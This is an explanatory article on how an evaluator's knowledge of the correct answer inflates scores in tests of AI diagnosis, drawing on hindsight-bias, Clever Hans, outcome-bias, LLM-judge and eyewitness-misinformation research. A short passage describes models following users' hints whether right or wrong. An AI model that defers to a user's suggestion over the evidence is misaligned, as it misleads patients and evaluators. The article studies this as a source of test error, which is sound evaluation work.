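# Evaluator hindsight in tests of AI diagnosis and reasoning

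## What is evaluator hindsight, and where can it enter a test?

People who test an AI model on medical diagnosis usually give it a patient's case and compare its answer with the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. The person who prepares the case tends to know that diagnosis. Evaluator hindsight is the influence of this knowledge on the test, whether or not the evaluator notices it. It can arise with any problem whose answer the evaluator knows, including logic puzzles and mathematics, but it is clearest in medicine, because a diagnosis can take years and people interpret the patient's history differently once they know the diagnosis.

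Suppose a woman sees one doctor after another for six years about tiredness, nausea and dizzy spells before a specialist diagnoses Addison's disease, a rare failure of the adrenal glands. After the diagnosis, she tells a chatbot about the tiredness and dizziness, and also about a craving for salt and a darkening of the creases in her palms. The chatbot answers "Addison's disease", and she concludes that it would have spared her the six years.

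Her test shows that the chatbot can connect the description she gave it with Addison's disease, but it provides little evidence of whether the chatbot would have done so in year one. Her palms may not have darkened by then, or she may not have thought to mention them. She might also have talked at length about a stressful job that she now leaves out. She also doesn't know how often the chatbot would suggest Addison's disease to tired, dizzy people who do not have it. A fair test of her conclusion would need what she told the first doctor, in roughly the words she used then.

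People draw this inference in real life. Fidji Simo, formerly OpenAI's second-ranking executive, searched for roughly nine months before she was diagnosed with POTS, a nervous-system disorder. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, she said she believed today's AI tools would have greatly shortened that search. "I was a textbook case," she said. She may well be right, but she could only call her case textbook after learning which condition she had.

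The case of Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, is better evidence. OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026) recounts that she entered her symptoms after years of misdiagnoses, ChatGPT suggested hereditary spastic paraplegia, and genetic testing later confirmed it. Nobody knew the diagnosis when she wrote her message, so hindsight could not have shaped it. But her first sign was a seizure at 19, according to mHealthSpot's *Woman diagnosed with rare condition using ChatGPT*, and by the time she asked she had about four more years of illness to describe, so her case does not show what ChatGPT would have suggested from the seizure alone.

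### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide it into three components:

- Memory distortion concerns one's own earlier judgment. A doctor who gave heart failure a 30% chance later remembers having said 60%. Researchers detect this by comparing the remembered estimate with the recorded one.
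- Inevitability is a belief about the world: given those symptoms, it had to be heart failure. Researchers ask people how far they agree that no other outcome was possible, or compare the probability estimates of people who know the outcome with those of people who do not.
- Foreseeability is a belief about oneself: I could have seen it coming.

The woman with the chatbot makes something like the foreseeability error on the machine's behalf.

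Trying to ignore a known outcome does not work well. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes the 1975 experiments with which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff opened the field, using historical, political and clinical scenarios. Participants rated an outcome as more probable when he told them it had happened. The effect persisted when he told them to ignore the outcome and when he asked them to judge as someone who had never heard it. Later researchers tried warning people about the bias, with limited success, and others found the same bias in doctors. Blank and colleagues also summarize a visual version, in which people who know what a blurred picture shows believe they could have recognized it much earlier than they or others did.

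Hindsight is still useful. Roese and Vohs place the error in how people use the knowledge. A doctor treating a patient today should look at the newest X-ray, but it would be a mistake to blame a colleague for not having seen, years ago, what only that X-ray reveals. Likewise, the woman with Addison's disease should tell the chatbot everything if she wants advice about her treatment.

Hindsight bias is an error in a person's judgment, while evaluator hindsight is an effect on a test, and either can occur without the other. An evaluator might judge accurately how hard a case was and still put the salt craving in the first line. Both occur in the example, where the woman's knowledge shapes what she types and then what she concludes.

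### Following one test through its stages

Suppose a researcher tests a model on this woman's case. The reference diagnosis, which counts as the correct answer, is Addison's disease. People involved in the test are "informed" if they know this diagnosis while doing their part and "blind" if they don't. Knowledge of the answer can enter the test at seven points.

Hindsight can enter a test when evaluators choose the cases, because a history that makes sense in retrospect looks like better test material than one whose findings never quite fitted. For *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, three physicians reviewed 54 candidate cases, flagged those they considered overly simple or excessively rare or complex, and agreed on 30. These criteria are sensible, but hindsight bias distorts judgments of a case's difficulty when the rater can see the answer.

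Hindsight can enter when the case is written. Most tests use a vignette, a short written description of the patient's case, and its author commonly already knows the diagnosis. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), physicians prepared 180 vignettes and also supplied the reference reasoning that led to each diagnosis. Published case reports have the same weakness, since their authors write them after learning the diagnosis and may use words that hint at it. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* acknowledges this among its limitations.

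The way a case is written up can considerably change how well a model diagnoses it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different texts about the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asked for the most likely of 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time on a text reconstructed mainly from the record made on arrival. They were right 39.7% of the time on summaries like those test builders use, written by a language model from the later records, and 45.3% of the time on the histories in the hospital's discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every text left the gaps about as large. Hindsight does not explain the whole difference, because the hospital data contain no doctor's notes from the bedside on arrival. The later texts therefore also include facts that a doctor could have learned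 by asking, without knowing the diagnosis. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

**Wording the prompt.** A leading prompt is one whose wording suggests a particular answer. For example, "Which hormonal disorder could explain this?" suggests a hormonal cause, while "What could explain this?" allows any cause.

**Selecting and ordering the facts.** A case description can list a patient's salt craving first, or twelfth, after the stressful job and the family history of migraine. The person who orders the facts often also chooses which ones to include, and even a hunch can guide that choice. In a 2023 Inquirer Technology story, *ChatGPT diagnosis pinpoints child's illness*, a mother copied her son's MRI notes into ChatGPT line by line and added that he would not sit cross-legged, which she took as a sign of a structural problem. She did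 this without knowing that he had tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. Someone who already knew the diagnosis would know which details to add.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) estimates how much choosing facts in hindsight improves diagnosis. When a model had to request facts without knowing what it would find, it diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases correctly after three requests. When the model first saw the complete case and picked the three most useful facts, a fresh run given only those facts reached 73.5%. Some requests in the first condition had produced nothing new, but when Ling matched the number of facts case by case, retrospective choice still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. The model could solve all of these cases from the full file, which favours the retrospective condition. However, it picked the facts without seeing the reference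 diagnosis, which a human evaluator has usually seen.

Hindsight can enter through follow-up messages. The operator is the person who enters the case and writes any further messages. An operator who knows that the diagnosis is Addison's disease may ask, "And what about her skin?" if the model suggests depression, but has no reason to ask anything if it suggests Addison's.

An operator who lets the model try again after a wrong answer but ends the session after a right one is using answer-dependent stopping. A blind operator cannot do this because they don't know which answer is right.

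Hindsight can also enter during grading. Models often return a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and the grader must decide whether "adrenal problem" in fourth place counts as correct. The grader, whether a person or a program, needs to know the answer to do this, so researchers have to limit hindsight in another way, for instance by fixing a scoring rule before they see any output.

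A participant in a test can have the diagnosis without leaking it to the model. In some tests, a program supplies the results of examinations that the model orders, and test builders have worried about giving that program the final diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues compared such programs with and without the diagnosis and found that including it made the simulated laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. They did not test imaging or pathology reports, where free text leaves more room for hints.

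### Score inflation

The size of the effect has a simple definition:

Score inflation = accuracy with informed evaluators − accuracy with blind evaluators

Both figures must come from the same cases, with the same model and the same scoring. If a model gets 62 of 100 cases right with informed evaluators and 50 with blind ones, score inflation is 12 percentage points. Score inflation can also be negative, for example if informed evaluators overcorrect and hold back facts that a blind evaluator would pass on.

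Few published comparisons meet this definition. The gap that Zhu and colleagues measured is not score inflation, because their texts differ in the information they contain as well as in what the writer knew. Ling's comparison changes who picks the facts and how much they have seen, but nobody in it is informed in the sense used here. The definition also excludes the effect of an informed person having chosen the cases, because both sets of evaluators work on the same ones.

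### Three problems that resemble it

**Training-data contamination** means that the model's training data included the case or its answer. The help then comes from the model's memory, so blinding the operators would not remove it. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* used vignettes that were never released publicly. This protects well against contamination but not against evaluator hindsight, because even a new vignette that nobody else has seen can point to its answer in every line.

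**Agreement with the user** is a model's tendency to follow the user's hints, whether they are right or wrong. In a test, the evaluator may supply those hints. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that the accuracy of six models fell markedly when simulated patients brought cognitive biases to the conversation, although ordinary conversation changed accuracy by no more than 6 percentage points. That fits a tendency to follow the user, though biased patients may also have reported their symptoms differently. An evaluator who knows the right answer hints towards it, so a model that follows the user will look better than it is.

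**Unrepresentative case selection** limits which patients a score applies to. Case reports may overrepresent unusual and instructive illnesses, and any test that needs a reference diagnosis must leave out patients nobody managed to diagnose. The story in To Vima mentions one such test, on 90 complex rare-disease cases that doctors had already solved. A researcher could pick such cases at random, keep every operator blind to the answers, and obtain an accurate score that still gives little information about how the AI would perform in an ordinary clinic. Unrepresentative selection overlaps with evaluator hindsight only when knowledge of the answer guides the choice of cases.

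### Clever Hans

The standard demonstration of evaluator hindsight involves Hans, a stallion that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans appeared to read, count, add and tell the date, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. Trickery seemed unlikely because he also answered strangers when von Osten was absent. In September a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals and found none.

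Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then ran the experiments that settled the matter. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, calls a trial "procedure with knowledge" if the questioner knew the answer and "procedure without knowledge" if he did not. He alternated the two so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or unwilling horse. In the addition tests without knowledge, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each problem with the sum known.

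| Task | Correct, questioner did not know | Correct, questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Across all the tasks, Hans scored 90 to 100% when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when he did not, and Pfungst attributed even those few successes to chance. Score inflation on the sums was 84 percentage points, nearly all of the horse's apparent ability.

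Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders to find out how the horse was getting the answers. Hans got 2 of 35 problems right when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could produce any answer he liked this way. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted to 20, Hans tapped 20. An operator's follow-up message can signal the right answer to a chatbot in the same way.

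The questioners did not know they were giving signals. Pfungst had given them himself before he discovered what they were, and several of the others still doubted his explanation afterwards. Neither the questioners' honesty nor the commission's careful watching protected against the effect. Pfungst exposed it by keeping the horse and the tasks the same and changing only whether the questioner knew the answer. Blinded tests of AI models use the same kind of comparison.

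Bystanders who know the answer can also affect a test. In one series Pfungst asked Hans for the weekday of various dates, supposedly without anyone knowing the answers, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper was standing by and had worked out those four. Most bystanders had no such influence. When some twenty onlookers knew the answers but the questioner did not, Hans solved only 2 of 21 problems. A bystander affected the result only if Hans was used to answering that person or regularly got his food from them. Such cases were few, but the keeper's was enough to convince Pfungst that nobody present should know the solution in a trial without knowledge.

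## How does knowing the diagnosis change the way people judge a case and grade an answer?

People often don't notice that knowing an answer changes their judgment, just as the people who questioned Clever Hans didn't notice they were giving answers away. In a test of AI diagnosis, knowing the answer can affect how hard someone thinks a case is, how much they think its description gives away, and how they grade the model's answer.

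### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) measured the effect with short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, or a patient's course in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the passage. One set of results for the war looked like this:

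| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, no outcome reported | Average estimate, this outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Telling students that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they assigned to it in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False reports had this effect too, so the students were not simply recognizing where the evidence had pointed all along. A report roughly doubled the odds they gave an outcome, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely.

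The reports also changed which facts students thought mattered. Students read in the passage that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Someone who writes up a patient's history also has to judge how relevant each symptom is.

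The effect barely shrank when Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points when they answered as if they had not known the outcome, and 8.7 points when they predicted the answers of other students who did not know it. An evaluator who knows the diagnosis and tries to judge how hard a vignette would be for a model has much the same task as the students who predicted others' answers.

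### Doctors who know the diagnosis

Hal Arkes and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 75 physicians in 1981. The physicians read about a 37-year-old bartender with a painful, hot and swollen knee, who soon developed similar symptoms in his other knee and one wrist. They assigned probabilities to four possible diagnoses, adding up to 100%. One group saw only the history. For the others, the first sentence of the case named one of the four diagnoses as correct, and they estimated the probabilities they would have assigned without knowing it.

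The uninformed group gave a probability of 44% to Reiter's syndrome, a joint inflammation that follows an infection, and 29% to gout. Hindsight bias appeared only for the two less likely diagnoses, hepatitis and arthritis after a streptococcal infection. Physicians who believed one of these was correct gave it two to three times the probability that the uninformed group did. This fits Fischhoff's finding about unlikely outcomes, and it is a problem for AI tests, which often use cases because the diagnosis was hard to see.

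Many test cases come from clinicopathologic conferences, where a doctor reasons through a real patient's case in front of an audience before someone announces the confirmed diagnosis. Microsoft's benchmark, which uses an automated judge to score answers, draws on published cases of this kind. *Hindsight bias: an impediment to accurate probability estimation in clinicopathologic conferences* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) studied 160 physicians and trainees at four such conferences. Half estimated the probability of five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half heard the diagnosis first, then gave the probabilities they thought they would have assigned without knowing it. The correct diagnosis received the highest probability from 30% of those who answered before the announcement and 50% of those who answered after it.

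Suppose a test builder asks colleagues who know the diagnosis whether they would have solved a case, and half say yes. On Dawson's figures, the share who would have ranked the correct diagnosis first without knowing it may be closer to 30%. This overestimate could make a model that scores 40% look worse than the doctors when it did better.

The same misjudgment can help the model when the evaluator decides what to leave in the vignette. One more clue seems to give little away when the case already seems obvious, so an evaluator who knows the diagnosis may keep a sentence that settles it for a reader who doesn't. This is an inference from the experiments, in which participants estimated probabilities but did not judge hints.

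According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, people who review past care knowing how a case ended will think the correct diagnosis was more probable at the time than it really was. If a claim that AI would have caught what doctors missed relies on such a review, then even before anyone tests the AI, the doctors' performance looks worse than it was.

Experience only partly protects against hindsight bias. In Dawson's study, less experienced physicians showed the bias consistently, while more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. This seems to conflict with Arkes's result, where the bias appeared only for unlikely diagnoses. Perhaps a hard case surprises experienced physicians enough to remind them that they would have missed it, but neither result establishes this. Experienced physicians may therefore be better at judging how hard a difficult case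 is, though it would be safer to have them estimate this before they learn the answer.

### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Hindsight bias is small on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of r = .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome would give a higher estimate than one who doesn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

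This average combines studies in which people differed in how familiar they were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received. Both affected the size of the effect, and general-knowledge questions could produce unusually large effects. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change the decisions of anywhere from no one to a maximum of 7 to 27% of people, depending on these conditions.

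Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have also given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), with 890 participants, the informed group's estimates were 0.60 standard deviations higher, or about 66% on the same scale as before. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to ignore the outcome, with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference, and the combined effect across all their comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 53%.

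So we shouldn't assume that every informed evaluator badly misjudges every case, but a small bias can still matter in a test if it always points the same way. If an evaluator makes each of 100 vignettes slightly more suggestive of its diagnosis, adding another 100 written the same way will make the score more precise without removing the bias. The r = .17 can't be converted into percentage points of score inflation, because it describes people's estimates and not how a model responds to what those people write.

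Warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. The most promising technique is to make people think seriously about the alternatives. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias by asking people to consider how other outcomes could have happened, and Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced it by asking people who knew the diagnosis to list reasons why each possible diagnosis might have been correct.

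An evaluator preparing the Addison's case could do this by writing down why the same patient might have had depression, anemia or an underactive thyroid. That might prompt them to restore the stressful job to the history. However, these experiments measured whether the exercise improved people's probability estimates, so it may not produce a neutral vignette. Where possible, it's simpler to ask a doctor who has never learned the diagnosis.

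### Judging the reasoning by its result

Knowing the diagnosis can also lead to outcome bias when people grade a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result gives no new information about whether the decision was sensible. Unlike hindsight bias, it can occur even when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome was.

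Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed that people rate the same decision lower after a bad outcome, even when they are told the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

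Across the matched pairs of cases in this experiment, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher than failed ones. The students rated the success higher in 44% of pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect smaller. In Baron and Hershey's five studies, participants who were asked felt they should not consider the outcome, but they did so anyway.

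Doctors' assessments of diagnostic reasoning also shift with the outcome. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder* (2017), 37 physicians read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case and chose from a list the cognitive biases they saw. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct and 3.45 when it implied that it was wrong. They showed essentially no agreement about which biases were present, so the implied outcome influenced their verdicts far more consistently than the reasoning did.

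A grader could make the same error with a model that answers "Addison's disease" after a poor argument. Knowing the answer is right, the grader may mistake a lucky guess for insight. The grader may also judge a careful argument for depression to be careless because the patient turned out not to have depression. Outcomes can still be informative, as Baron and Hershey point out, because a good result may be evidence of something the decision-maker knew and the judge didn't. But a grader who has the model's full written argument and the same facts about the patient has much less need to infer the argument's quality from the result.

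Scoring only the result also loses information. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark in which models find associations between images or ideas, compared two ways of scoring the same 100 reasoning paths. Scoring by outcome often gave similar marks to models that reached correct answers by different routes. In one example, both models could receive a 4 for their final answers, but a language model that scored their steps gave them 1.3 and 1.8. The two methods therefore measure different things, but the claim that the higher-scoring model reasoned better depends on the language model's step scores being accurate.

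### How a reference answer affects the grader

A grader who never saw the reference diagnosis couldn't be influenced by it, but would have to diagnose the patient themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a version of this with language models as graders. Each model answered the question first, then used its answer as a guide for grading. Models that answered correctly became much better at spotting wrong answers, but those that answered incorrectly became worse, since they could penalize a correct answer for disagreeing with their own. Withholding the reference diagnosis may therefore just make graders rely on a less reliable diagnosis of their own.

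Whether a reference answer helps a judge depends largely on how many good answers the question has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a language-model judge on questions with one correct answer each. Its accuracy, averaged so that correct and incorrect answers counted equally, was 64.5% without help, 85.2% with relevant background information, and 91.9% with the reference answer instead. Part of the gain from the reference answer comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

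The result was quite different when the task was to check sentences for errors against a source article. A reference text is only one of many versions that can be faithful to an article. A judge given the reference instead of the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither. The reference led it to mark correct sentences as wrong.

Incomplete references can cause a similar problem with short answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges who compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references had gaps. For 26 answers that reference-based labels had marked wrong but human annotators considered factually correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave averages between 0.645 and 0.780. A match with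 the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may need a second look. For example, "primary adrenal insufficiency" should not lose marks because the answer key has only "Addison's disease".

For a diagnosis test, this suggests using the reference to score the final diagnosis but being more careful with it when grading the rest of the answer. Several lists of possible conditions might have been reasonable for a tired, dizzy patient, and a grader who compares each list with the one in the case report may mark down a sensible one.

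The best direct evidence on worked reasoning comes from physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five recent language models mark 1,151 school and university questions, giving them the official solution, a false solution or none. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers. False solutions made the marks less accurate, so the models were relying on the solution they were given instead of checking the physics. However, false solutions did not change how the models ranked the answers, which could happen if a false solution made a model mark every answer more harshly.

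The human markers in this part of the study also had the reference answers, so some of the closer agreement may have come from people and models following the same key. The experiment doesn't show how the people would have marked without it. GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote all the student answers, so it's uncertain how well the findings apply to the longer and more polished arguments of current models.

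Essays were harder for the models to grade. Giving the models example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays still barely matched the human markers' ranking. A test builder who compares only the averages could miss this. Free-text diagnostic reasoning partly resembles both a physics solution and an essay, so a grader that handles the final diagnosis well may still judge the reasoning behind it poorly.

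A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked models to grade against them. The models often graded by their own answers instead, even with prompts designed to prevent this. A model probably has a firmer answer of its own for a simple fact than for a derivation it would have to work through, which would explain the apparent conflict with the physics results. In a difficult medical case, it's hard to know in advance whether a judge will follow the reference or its own answer, so researchers would have to check its grades against those of doctors.

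### What the grader does not need to know

Graders need the reference diagnosis, but they don't need to know who or what produced the answer. Hiding the source matters most when a test compares a model with doctors, or a new model with an old one, because a grader may hope or expect that one side will win.

Clinical trials offer a close parallel, because an assessor who judges whether a patient has improved may know whether that patient received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors to judge yes-or-no outcomes. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. At that rate, if blinded assessors found that a treatment halved the odds of a bad outcome, unblinded assessors would find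 that it cut them by 68%. A more recent analysis of 43 trials, most of them with highly subjective outcomes, estimated the exaggeration at 29%, with a plausible range of 8% to 45%.

However, in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials and found no average difference in estimated effects between trials with and without blinding. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, unblinded trials gave almost exactly the same results on average as blinded ones, though the uncertainty range allows for unblinded trials exaggerating the effect by up to about 14%.

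Moustgaard and colleagues compared separate trials, which can also differ in their patients, treatments and quality, and they acknowledge that such differences could have hidden an effect. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. Their comparison is closer to the definition of score inflation, so it deserves more weight here. But trials that use both kinds of assessor may be unusual, and Moustgaard's result is a good reason not to assume a 36% exaggeration everywhere. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

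Removing names from the answers may not be enough to hide who wrote them. A doctor might write "?Addison's, check cortisol" where a chatbot writes four tidy paragraphs, and a grader will soon learn to tell them apart. Putting every answer into the same short format would help, but it would also hide differences in how clearly the doctor and the chatbot explained themselves.

A rubric can also bias grading if researchers write it with particular answers in mind. Suppose they see that their model answered "adrenal problem" and only then decide that naming the right organ earns full credit. Every grader could apply this rule honestly, without knowing who gave each answer, and the model would still benefit because the researchers chose the rule to help it.

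Writing the rubric before anyone sees an answer prevents this, but such a rubric will miss some correct answers, as the 66 wrong rejections show, so researchers will sometimes have good reason to change it. Whoever decides on a change should not know which system gave the disputed answer or how the change would affect the scores. The graders should then apply the new rule to all the answers, including those already marked.

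## What do leading-question and misinformation experiments show about an informed questioner?

Unlike a grader's knowledge, which can change only the mark, a questioner's knowledge can change the answer itself. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have measured this effect since the 1970s, mostly by varying a few words in a question. Such small changes are enough to suggest an answer, and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the person who gave it knew it.

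### One verb and one road sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked about how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Only nine students read the word "hit". The others, in groups of the same size, read a different verb:

| Verb in the question | Average speed estimate |
|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 mph |
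| Collided | 39.3 mph |
| Bumped | 38.1 mph |
| Hit | 34.0 mph |
| Contacted | 31.8 mph |

The verb in the question changed the students' average speed estimate by up to 9 mph, while the real speed of the cars made hardly any difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph. The students could barely judge speed, so the verb probably had more influence on their estimates.

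In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of another accident. Fifty answered a speed question containing the verb "smashed", fifty answered one containing "hit", and fifty weren't asked about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. So the verb "smashed" made people more likely to report a detail that the speed question hadn't mentioned. An evaluator who writes that a patient's skin has "bronzed", when the patient said "tanned", may likewise suggest a disease without naming it.

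Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested whether a question could change what people recognized by sight. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stopped at a junction and then knocked down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned a sign in passing. Some were asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign, and the others were asked the same question with "yield sign" instead.

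Twenty minutes later, the students saw both versions of the slide and tried to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 75% of the time if the question had mentioned the correct sign and 41% if it had mentioned the wrong one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Did the witnesses misremember?

Loftus argued that the question altered the original memory, or at least made it very hard to retrieve. In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected that the results would look the same if nobody's memory had changed. Some witnesses might never have taken in the sign, and so relied on the question. Others might have remembered both signs but trusted the experimenter more than their own memory.

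In McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, people watched slides of a repairman with, for example, a hammer, and then read an account that called it a screwdriver. Suppose that 40 out of 100 witnesses remember the hammer. Without the false account, the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver, and half of them guess correctly, so 70 witnesses are right. If 30 of the 60 have picked up "screwdriver" from the account, they choose it and only the remaining 30 guess, so the total falls to 55. Accuracy drops by 15 points even though all 40 witnesses still remember the hammer.

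McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the final test so that witnesses chose between the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account. Misled witnesses should still have done worse if the false account had damaged their memory of the hammer, but not if they had only been guessing or deferring, because "screwdriver" was no longer an option. In six experiments, misled witnesses were right about 72% of the time and the others about 75%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

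Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that a choice between two items was too crude to detect a small impairment, because so many people get it right by guessing. A student, William Benzing, had repeated the experiment but let witnesses spread betting points over four tools. Misled witnesses did worse even when the suggested tool was not among the options. The effect was much smaller than on the original test, though, and Loftus and her colleagues accepted that a good part of the original effect may come from people who never took in the tool they were shown and favoured the suggested one.

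The reply also describes witnesses who saw a green car and later read that it was blue. When they picked the car's color from a chart, some chose a bluish green. That choice looks like a blend of two memories, though McCloskey and Zaragoza thought they might remember both colors and choose a compromise.

Earlier, Loftus had tried to identify people who were merely deferring. In one of the 1978 experiments, she and her colleagues told students that the questionnaire might have mentioned a different sign from the one on the slide, and asked which sign had been in each. Of the 17 students who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only 12% reported the mismatch correctly. This is some evidence against deliberate deference, but many of them may never have noticed the sign on the slide.

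Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, asked about each item separately. Their 72 students saw, for instance, a can of Coke on a desk and then read about either a can of 7-Up or just a "soft-drink can". Of the students misled about the brand, 43% said they had seen the Coke and 62% said they had seen the 7-Up. Of those who read about a "soft-drink can", 65% said they had seen the Coke. Both groups were equally good at rejecting a third brand that neither had seen or read about. This may be why McCloskey and Zaragoza found so little effect, since people who know they did not see a wrench can choose the hammer without remembering it.

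Some students may have rejected the Coke because they remembered the 7-Up and assumed there was only one can. But 19% of the misled students said they had seen both, so this cannot explain everyone's answers. Students who wrongly accepted the suggested item were also more confident, on average, than those who correctly rejected it, so their confidence did not help identify the correct answers.

Loftus and Hoffman (1989) accepted part of the objection, agreeing that a witness who answers "screwdriver" need not have a damaged memory of a hammer. Later evidence suggests that memory impairment exists but is small. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, combined 44 comparisons that used McCloskey and Zaragoza's test. Only 14 found a significant effect, but across all 44, misled witnesses were right 71.7% of the time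 and those not misled 75.8%. Researchers may also have left some null results unpublished, which would make the true difference smaller.

The most recent work also finds a mixture of causes. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated the road-sign study online with a crash filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when participants could bet points on four options, and the researchers conclude that going along with the experiment explains part of it. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies and finds an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen witness who received no false information would be more accurate than a misled one about 70%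 of the time. Warning people after they had received the false information reduced the effect, which is easier to explain if some of them had been relying on the suggestion than if it had erased their memory of what they saw.

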